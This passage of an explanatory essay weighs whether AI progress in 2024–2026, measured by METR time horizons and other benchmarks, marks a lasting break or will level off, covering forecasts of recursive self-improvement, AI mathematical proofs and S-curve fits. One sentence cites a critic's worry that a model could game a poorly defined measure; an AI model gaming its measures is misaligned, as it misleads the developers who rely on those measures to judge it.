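# Is recent AI progress a break with history, or will it level off?

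## What counts as a break, a steady trend and a plateau

Between 2024 and 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) models improved quickly, above all at programming and mathematics. Observers disagree about whether this is a lasting change of pace, a one-off jump that will flatten out, or a steady trend that was always fast. The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable at a given date, and especially coding agents, which write, run and correct software over many steps with little human help. People on different sides often look at the same charts, but they use "break" and "plateau" to mean different things.

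### How opinion swung

Developers build a modern language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it tries tasks, and training adjusts it to favour the attempts that score well. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and a former head of AI at Tesla, described RL to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The model makes perhaps hundreds of attempts at a maths problem, and training checks them against the known answer and reinforces every step of the successful ones, including wrong turns. RL suits checkable tasks, whose results a program can mark right or wrong.

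Up to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the big gains came from pretraining larger models on more text. The writer Cal Newport reported in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that AI companies then ran into diminishing returns and turned to refining existing pretrained models. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, which was trained largely by reinforcement learning (RL) to work through a problem at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, while the older GPT-4o solved 12%. Accuracy also kept rising with more RL and more thinking time per question, which gave companies a second way to improve models with more computing power.

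A year later, the mood was pessimistic. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and reviewers found it a little better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming", and Newport asked whether AI was about as good as it would get for a while. On 23 August, the public radio station WUSF (2025) aired a segment that also covered an MIT report casting doubt on AI's value in the workplace, talk of a bubble from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a dip in technology shares.

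Test results showed no such slump. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The best 50% time horizon rose from 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024 to 3 hours with the disappointing GPT-5 in August 2025, according to figures from METR's chart cited in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

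Roytburg (2025) wrote in Fortune that Karpathy's interview that October sent shockwaves through the technology world. Karpathy expected a "decade of agents", while others had promised a year of them. He said that agents could not replace an employee or an intern because "they just don't work", and that they had been little help in building nanochat, his small chatbot, where they kept mistaking unusual code for ordinary code.

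Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. Karpathy went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026).

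This reversal is often cited as an example of a sudden break, but it was narrower than the headlines suggested. In October Karpathy already used agents daily and thought them impressive. According to Patel's transcript, he denied that they could do an employee's job, partly because they had no lasting memory of what a user had told them. He changed how he wrote code in December, but still compared the agents' mistakes to those of a hasty junior developer. In a post that the newsletter Ramblings of a Software Craftsman (2026) reprinted in early January, he described tools that had arrived over roughly the past year. Other programmers had changed how they worked earlier. Ronacher (2025), a software developer who founded a company that year, was already working "almost entirely hands-off" with Anthropic's agent Claude Code in June.

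In April 2026 Anthropic gave its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. METR added an early version to its chart on 8 May, warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. By November the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked first and second by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. People now argued about the shape of the curve, and few still claimed that agents did not work at all.

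### Five shapes of growth

Take the steady exponential first. A quantity grows exponentially when it doubles in every equal stretch of time. If y is the time horizon, A its starting value, t the time elapsed and d the doubling time, then

y = A × 2^(t/d).

METR's original paper put d at about seven months for the period since 2019.

Growth of this kind is hard to read on an ordinary chart. Lee's list runs from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 through 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. At one centimetre to the hour, GPT-3.5 sits less than a tenth of a millimetre above the bottom, GPT-4 less than a millimetre, GPT-5 three centimetres and Opus 4.6 twelve, so nearly all the growth appears to happen at the end. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so every doubling has the same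 height, whether it is from 30 seconds to one minute or from 6 hours to 12. If every doubling also takes the same time, the points fall on the straight line log₂ y = log₂ A + t/d. Its slope is 1/d, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

A level shift is a one-off jump after which progress continues at the old pace: on the logarithmic chart, the line breaks and resumes higher up, parallel to where it was. A slope change is a lasting change in the pace, so the line bends. Statisticians have a standard way to separate the two, which Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) set out in the corrigendum to their tutorial *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*. In slightly simplified notation it is

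Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂X + β₃(t − T₀)X,

where T₀ is the date of the suspected break and X is 0 before it and 1 after it. For AI, Y would be the logarithm of the time horizon. β₁ is the old slope, β₂ the size of the jump and β₃ the change in slope.

The distinction between a level shift and a slope change matters mainly in the long run. Suppose the time horizon is 1 hour and doubles every seven months. After 14 months, the old trend gives 4 hours. A fourfold level shift at the start gives 16 hours, and so does a slope change that cuts the doubling time to three and a half months, so the two can't be told apart from that date alone. After 28 months, the old trend gives 16 hours, the level shift 64 and the slope change 256. A level shift keeps a fixed lead over the old trend, here 14 months, while the lead from a slope change keeps growing.

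Real data can show both a jump in level and a steeper slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to four measures of progress. On three of the measures, the best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models starting higher and climbing faster. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well.

In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps getting shorter, so the curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic chart. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time for all the doublings never exceeds 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months. A common formula with this property is the hyperbola, y = C/(T − t), which becomes infinite at the date T; *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls such a point a singularity. For most quantities, an infinite value only means that the formula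 has stopped applying. Time horizon is an exception, because a machine that could do any task a human can do, at any length, would have an infinite time horizon. METR (2026) therefore accepts that there is a good argument for time horizon eventually growing superexponentially. But there is little data on how fast the doubling time would shorten, and in a well-known forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing that assumption alone moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

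Last is the S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve: growth that looks exponential at first, then slows and approaches a ceiling. An epidemic behaves this way, since the infection runs out of people to infect. With a ceiling L and an early growth rate k, the rate of growth at any moment is

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y.

While y is small the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is exponential. As y nears L the bracket shrinks to nothing.

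All of these labels depend on what the vertical axis shows. The other measure in wide use is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks. On the ECI, steady progress looks like a straight line on an ordinary scale. To compare the two measures, Epoch AI first takes the logarithm of the time horizon. So someone who calls AI progress exponential, based on time horizons, may fully agree with someone who calls it linear, based on the ECI.

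### Why an S-curve shows itself late

Sceptics often point out that every exponential in nature turns into an S-curve in the end. That is true, and the difficulty is to know when. Solving the growth equation gives y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t−T))), where T is now the turning point, the moment at half the ceiling when growth in absolute terms is fastest. The exponential that matches the curve's early stretch is E = L × e^(k(t−T)). Divide one by the other and the result is short:

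y/E = 1 − y/L.

When the S-curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is that same percentage below its matching exponential. Suppose that time horizons have a ceiling of 100 hours and double every seven months while they are still far below it.

| Months | S-curve (hours) | Matching exponential (hours) | S-curve lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 10% |
| 11 | 25 | 33 | 25% |
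| 22 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 33 | 75 | 300 | 75% |
| 44 | 90 | 900 | 90% |

METR puts the historical error in its estimates at a factor of about two in each direction. A measurement of 50 hours is then compatible with a true value of 100, so a single measurement cannot distinguish the two curves until the S-curve reaches about half its ceiling. In the example, that happens 22 months after it passes a tenth of its ceiling. An error of a factor of five would hide the bend until the S-curve reached four fifths of its ceiling. According to Lee, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66.

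A series of models gives more information than a single reading because some of the error averages out. But an analyst doesn't know the matching exponential in advance and has to fit one to the same noisy points, and a fitted exponential can closely match data from an S-curve. In an example from the blog post *Distinguishing logistic curves*, the S-curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)) reaches half its ceiling at x = 0, and the plain exponential 0.51 × e^(0.69x) stays within about 8% of it from an eighth of the ceiling to half. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) likewise concludes that, for time series in general, forecasts from fitted S-curves tend to be poor unless the data already run from before the turning point to after it.

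Competent people can draw opposite curves through the same data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that growth had already passed its turning point. METR sees no slowing in the same data, and objects that when only the left-hand side of an S-curve is available, tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports, the next model landed above the fitted S-curve. That result counts against the ceiling of that particular curve, but a higher ceiling would not be visible in the data yet.

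### A break in what?

A break in test results is a level shift or an increase in slope in a measure such as time horizon or the ECI. This is the easiest kind of break to look for, and most charts in the debate are about it.

A break at work is a sudden change in what people can hand over to AI in their jobs. It can happen without any break in test results. A programmer might delegate a type of task only once an agent gets it right nine times in ten. Even if the agent's success rate rises steadily over two years, the programmer's habits will still change within a month. Karpathy's phrase for December 2025, a "threshold of coherence", fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a jump in the underlying models. Different thresholds would also explain why Ronacher switched half a year earlier.

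Measured capability can also rise much faster than practical usefulness. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, developers with AI tools believed they were about 20% faster but were 19% slower. The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that METR's later estimate was a speedup of about 20%. Time horizons grew many times over during those years.

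A break in economic or social history is larger still, because growth, employment or daily life must leave the path it has followed for generations. In the October interview, Karpathy expected even artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of what a skilled human can, to blend into two and a half centuries of roughly 2% annual growth. He could consistently hold that view after changing his mind about coding agents in December. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* likewise treats adoption and the displacement of workers as uncertainties separate from how fast the technology advances. Showing a break in history therefore requires evidence beyond a break in test results: the gains must reach ordinary work, and the resulting changes in work must change the economy.

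### What people mean by a plateau

A plateau can mean a halt, where ability stops rising. It can also mean a slower pace, where the line on the logarithmic chart still rises, but less steeply, with no ceiling in sight. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) has separate scenarios for a stall and a slowdown, alongside scenarios for continued and accelerating progress. A third meaning is a pause between advances, which is closer to what Newport asked about in August 2025 with the words "for a while".

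Astral Codex Ten describes the record for the fastest aircraft as three or four generations of technology, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, each of which improved, reached its limit and gave way to a better one. The record kept rising after propellers levelled off. It stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because no government or company was willing to pay for a faster aircraft. We therefore can't tell from a flat curve alone whether progress has paused or stopped. That depends on whether a successor technology is on the way and whether anyone will fund it.

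## The case that the recent gains are a break

People who see a break expect the steeper line to last, and to lead to changes far outside the test results. They word the argument in different ways, but it comes down to four premises:

1. The pace of progress rose in 2025 and 2026.
2. The rise has a cause that will persist, because AI now helps to build AI.
3. Planning and error correction are general skills, so a model that has learned them can apply them to tasks of any length.
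4. No limit is in sight for the next year or so.

Together these make a loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner. This is usually called recursive self-improvement.

AI progress has observably sped up, at least in test results. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), the researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time of the 50% time horizon in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, half of METR's original figure. He also saw a big jump at the start of 2026, though the measurement was unreliable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone would also fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but he argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

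The premise about AI building AI is partly an observation and partly a prediction that AI's effect on the speed of progress will persist and grow. AI companies use their own models far more than they did. Between the start and the end of summer 2026, the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites both figures. But they measure use, and heavy use need not mean faster progress. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and then estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI accounting for about 80%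 of the speed-up. It adds that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the estimate.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, gave a detailed argument for the premise about long tasks on the blog Planned Obsolescence in February 2026. Debugging one failing test takes a person about an hour, and splitting the job among several people doesn't help, because each step depends on everything before it. In a month-long project, however, one person can build a shop's checkout while another builds the inventory panel. Cotra suggested that most very long software projects are made up of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing the others and keeping the records.

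METR's test set held 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, though imperfectly and from very precise specifications. Claims that agents could do more than this were extrapolation. Cotra doubted that splitting long projects among many workers would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that no worker needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

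Support for the last premise comes mostly from a lack of evidence against it. Zvi reported that METR had so far found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, and added that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In September 2026 Patel released a discussion with three AI researchers, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, under the quotation "We're nowhere near the ceiling." Cotra wrote in February that no solid trend ruled out the full automation of AI research within the year. This does not mean that trends pointed towards full automation, and she put the chance of it at 10%.

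### Who holds the view, and how firmly

Patel changed his mind during 2026. In December 2025 he described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term". AI companies were training models in one skill after another, such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel, and Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that betting on this method contradicted expecting human-like learners soon. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was only a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

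Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel still said that AI was worse than humans at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve famous mathematical problems but not edit his videos. He no longer believed, however, that these weaknesses would hold up AI research. He now thought a system could lack most human skills and still be good enough at research to produce a successor that had them.

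The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, went further that month. All its forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Zvi, who quotes the update in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028, and he warned against treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

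Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. He was surprised only that the public had not noticed how close the end was. According to Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, the end means what Amodei calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, which he thought 90% likely within ten years and likely within a few. His argument doesn't require the pace of progress to have risen, because on his account a steady exponential was always going to produce a break in history once it reached human level.

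Even people who take the argument seriously give quite different odds. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that the difference was not huge, since either figure would call for preparation. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that some of the most alarming statements of that autumn came from a small circle in AI safety whose members know one another well, and that even in that circle most people expected extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

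### The mathematical results of 2026

Patel said the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Within a year it was settling questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, as Shapira (2026) discussed in *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The “Off Switch" Debate*. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that no arrangement gives substantially more of these pairs than a suitable grid, and the model found arrangements that do. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

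On 8 September, OpenAI published its text on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* (2026). The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars. Patel wrote that the AI had needed 88 hours.

Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Their proof was in Lean, a language for writing proofs as code so that a program can check that every step follows from the ones before. Zvi reported that the proof was 17.4 million lines long and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. The cut brought the proof nearer to a length that people might study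 and learn from, but did not make it more correct, since the program can check millions of lines as well as thousands.

On 23 November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products of entries, but in the determinant some of the products have a minus sign. Those signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no such shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, both proofs came with versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer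 can check. The result is an algebraic counterpart of the more famous P ≠ NP conjecture but does not settle it.

This is better evidence of ability than a test score. The answers could not have leaked into the training data, because nobody had them, and a Lean proof leaves little room for dispute about whether it is correct. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but that is much less work than refereeing the proof.

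The run of famous proofs within seven months is weaker as evidence about pace. Like programmers' sudden switch to agents, it may only mean that steadily improving models passed a threshold, so it is as consistent with steady progress as with a lasting change of pace.

### Is mathematics a special case?

The obvious reply is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. A program can often check an attempted proof within minutes, while in other fields it may take generations to find out whether an idea is right. Patel's March 2026 interview *Terence Tao* gives the example of Copernicus, whose Sun-centred model, with its circular orbits, predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's ancient system. Training that rewarded accurate predictions would have favoured Ptolemy's system.

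The reply has also been right before. In 2023 Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson expected the gold medal to be just one more benchmark. Patel conceded in *Grant Sanderson*, recorded in June 2026, that Sanderson had been right. Progress has been uneven even within mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, saw very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields.

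Patel accepts nearly all of this, but he points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities that Ord finds missing, and that AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a theorem largely for the ideas it reveals. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and can find out by trying it. Trying thousands of recipes would therefore be valuable in a way that working through thousands of random conjectures is not. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which appeared in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that people could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

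Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that someone must first define the measure the AI will improve, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model cannot game. Patel replied that good measures exist. In pretraining, developers test how well a model predicts unseen text. They could also time how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or test whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Past inventions have also proved useful well beyond the measures that prompted them. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding.

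Wu's other worry was training data, which seems to require experts in every field. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better methods of generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers do that work without being experts in other fields, so an AI that is good at machine learning might be able to do it too.

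This is a fair answer for pretraining, where the measure is real and in daily use. It is less convincing for the rest, because a model can excel on hard, objective measures and still fail at an ordinary job, as GPT-6 does. Patel relies on the longer record, in which GPT-6 does basically everything better than GPT-3 did, though both are narrow. He expects automated research to compress that much progress into a single year. If he is right, only AI research needs to be easy to check for the gains to reach other fields later. Until then, an employer can learn little from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about what AI can do in an office.

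### How the forecasts fared

A view deserves more trust if events keep confirming it than if it needs repeated revision, and believers in a break often cite Cotra's forecasts as an example. On 14 January 2026, she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year, and an 80% chance that it would exceed about 15 hours. After METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours in February, she wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

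The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain and only half her median forecast. She revised her forecast because the best measured time horizon had risen from about five hours to 12 in two and a half months, with ten months of the year left. Her new guess was over 100 hours by December. Getting there from 12 hours takes about three doublings, or one every three and a half months, which is the pace that Greenblatt reported for 2025. Her revision therefore assumed that the recent pace would continue without further acceleration. The new guess is hard to test because 100 hours is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

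Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, were also too cautious, as were some close observers of the AI companies. In May, models reached the 80% time horizon that superforecasters had expected for the end of 2026. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like the one that followed at about 4%.

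Forecasts for 2025 had not been consistently too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a large survey were about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and much too low only on a test of hacking skills. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her own predictions for that year were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue. A change from roughly accurate forecasts to ones that are too low is what one would expect if progress had sped up. But this is only one year's evidence, and the forecasts that failed relied heavily on a single measure.

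The most detailed forecast of a break is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain fully automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence within the year. The dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, his co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* reported that, within weeks of publication, OpenAI's newest models matched the fast curve the team had predicted for time horizons rather than METR's seven-month doubling trend.

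The authors have since graded themselves twice, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and, that August, in AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These are some of the dated predictions and the outcomes they found:

| Prediction | Date in the scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
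| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | 0–2 months |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About four months, on the ECI |
| China merges its AI projects and puts computing power first | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |

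In February 2026 the team put progress on its numerical predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, two years of the story take just over three. In August it raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. Part of that increase may be due to the team dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had fallen far behind the scenario. The pace of the time horizon also depends heavily on what it is compared with. In the first grading, it was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on work inside OpenAI fall even further short of the scenario.

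Based on METR's report, the team thought by November that AI's speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. The speed-up had been one of the scenario's weak points. At the end of 2025, the team estimated it at about the level it had originally assumed for the scenario's starting date.

The team's forecasts have moved in both directions. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and other new models, Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November, Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The team deserves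 credit for publishing these changes, but if a few months of data can move a forecast by three years, the data do not determine the date very precisely.

Some of the boldest predictions from this side can soon be checked. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Greenblatt once put the chance of that at around 6%, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* In the model run that the *AI 2027* team uses for its grading, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task that the leading company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

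## The case that progress will level off

Forecasts of a superhuman coder in 2027 assume that the methods behind the recent gains will keep working until then. People who expect a plateau think those methods will run out sooner. In their view, a new training method brings fast gains at first, because developers can make the easy improvements and raise spending from almost nothing. Later improvements cost more and bring less. Progress then continues only if someone has found another method by then, which isn't guaranteed.

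Language models have so far had two such methods. Pretraining carried them to GPT-4 and then brought diminishing returns, and RL took over in late 2024. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and everything since to souping it up, which he thinks improves products but won't produce more large leaps. Ge and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that anyone who extends METR's exponential into the future is betting that new breakthroughs will keep coming. They find that bet understandable, since the past decade had plenty of breakthroughs, but they see no guarantee that more will follow.

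A milder version of the case is that progress will slow without reaching a ceiling. The blog post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (RL) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company that spends 2% of its computing power on RL can increase that share 25-fold, to half, by moving computing power from other uses. After that, it can at most double the share. Doubts about scaling have also persisted despite the gains of 2026. In November, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Stanford AI100 report* that Stanford's hundred-year study of AI had found scaling to be hitting limits.

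### Marcus on tools and harnesses

In May 2026, days after METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to people who read the chart as a sign of imminent superintelligence. He granted that Mythos was very good at coding and that Claude Code was a real advance. But he thought much of the recent gain probably came from what developers had built around the models, such as harnesses (software that lets a model run code, shows it the result and has it try again) and verification, in which a program checks the output against fixed rules.

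Marcus calls these tools symbolic because they follow explicit rules, as ordinary software does, while a neural network learns patterns from examples. He has long argued for combining the two. He thinks the progress of 2026 vindicates that approach but is little evidence of what spending another trillion dollars on larger models would achieve. He also expects smaller gains where no program can check the answer.

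Gary Marcus calls the assumption that exponential growth will continue the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby that doubles its weight in four months will not keep doubling it until college. AI might run short of energy or chips, or current methods might be unable to solve some problems at all. The comparison is persuasive because everyone knows roughly how much an adult weighs. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for AI, so the comparison gives a reason to expect progress to level off but doesn't show at what point.

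His claim about harnesses is easier to test. When METR (2026) moved to new testing software in January, it ran five models on the same tasks under the old and new systems. The switch raised some models' time horizons and lowered others', by about a third at most. The differences between models were far larger. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon rose from 9 to 289 minutes under the old system and from 6 to 270 minutes under the new one.

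Software around the model can hardly explain a thirtyfold rise when the testing system stayed the same. Tools still contribute, since METR picks a suitable harness for each model and developers train newer models to use tools well. The comparison also ends with a model from November 2025, before most of the months Marcus had in mind.

Marcus also complains that METR's headline figure requires only 50% success, which he considers a low bar when unreliability is the main weakness of these systems. That is a fair warning to anyone planning to leave an agent unsupervised, but it has less bearing on whether progress will level off, because a stricter standard mostly shortens the measured time horizons without changing how fast they grow. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher levels, though it would need many more tasks to measure a 99% time horizon. The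 50% is also an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely between them. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest.

### Two S-curves multiplied together

The most developed statistical argument for a plateau is in a February 2026 paper by Ge and colleagues. They used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Ten of the 15 came out in 2024 or 2025. They first fitted a single S-curve to the models' time horizons and found a turning point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. METR had also tried an S-curve, but found a turning point far in the future.

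An S-curve's growth begins to slow when it reaches half its ceiling. METR measured time horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. The curve's halfway point is therefore around 100 minutes, and its ceiling is roughly 200 minutes, a little over three hours.

The team's second model gives a reason for the shape. It splits a model's ability into a base part B, which comes from pretraining and other ordinary training, and a reasoning part R, which is zero for models that don't reason at length:

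h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R).

Here h is the time horizon, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants fitted to the data, and B (base ability) and R (reasoning) each follow an S-curve. The team multiplies B and R because reasoning is useless without a good base model and makes a good one much better. In the fitted model, base ability turned on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the first reasoning model came out, and reasoning was due to turn on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

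The paper also proves a theorem about the product of any number of S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. The product grows exponentially until the first curve turns, then more and more slowly as the others turn, and levels off after the last. For example, if three components each double every year, their product grows eightfold a year. Growth falls to fourfold a year when the first component levels off, falls to twofold when the second does, and stops when the third does.

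Under this theorem, growth can only slow, but METR's data show it speeding up. In METR's January update, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The fitted model can speed up only because its formula includes a "1 +" that the theorem leaves out. While R is tiny, the bracket stays close to 1 and only base ability drives growth. Once R is large enough to matter, its growth adds to that of base ability. The theorem therefore shows how a product of S-curves ends, but it doesn't account for the recent acceleration.

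To compare the curves, the team squared each curve's gap from each measured time horizon and averaged the squares. The last column shows the square root of that average, which is roughly how far the curve typically falls from a measurement.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Product of two S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
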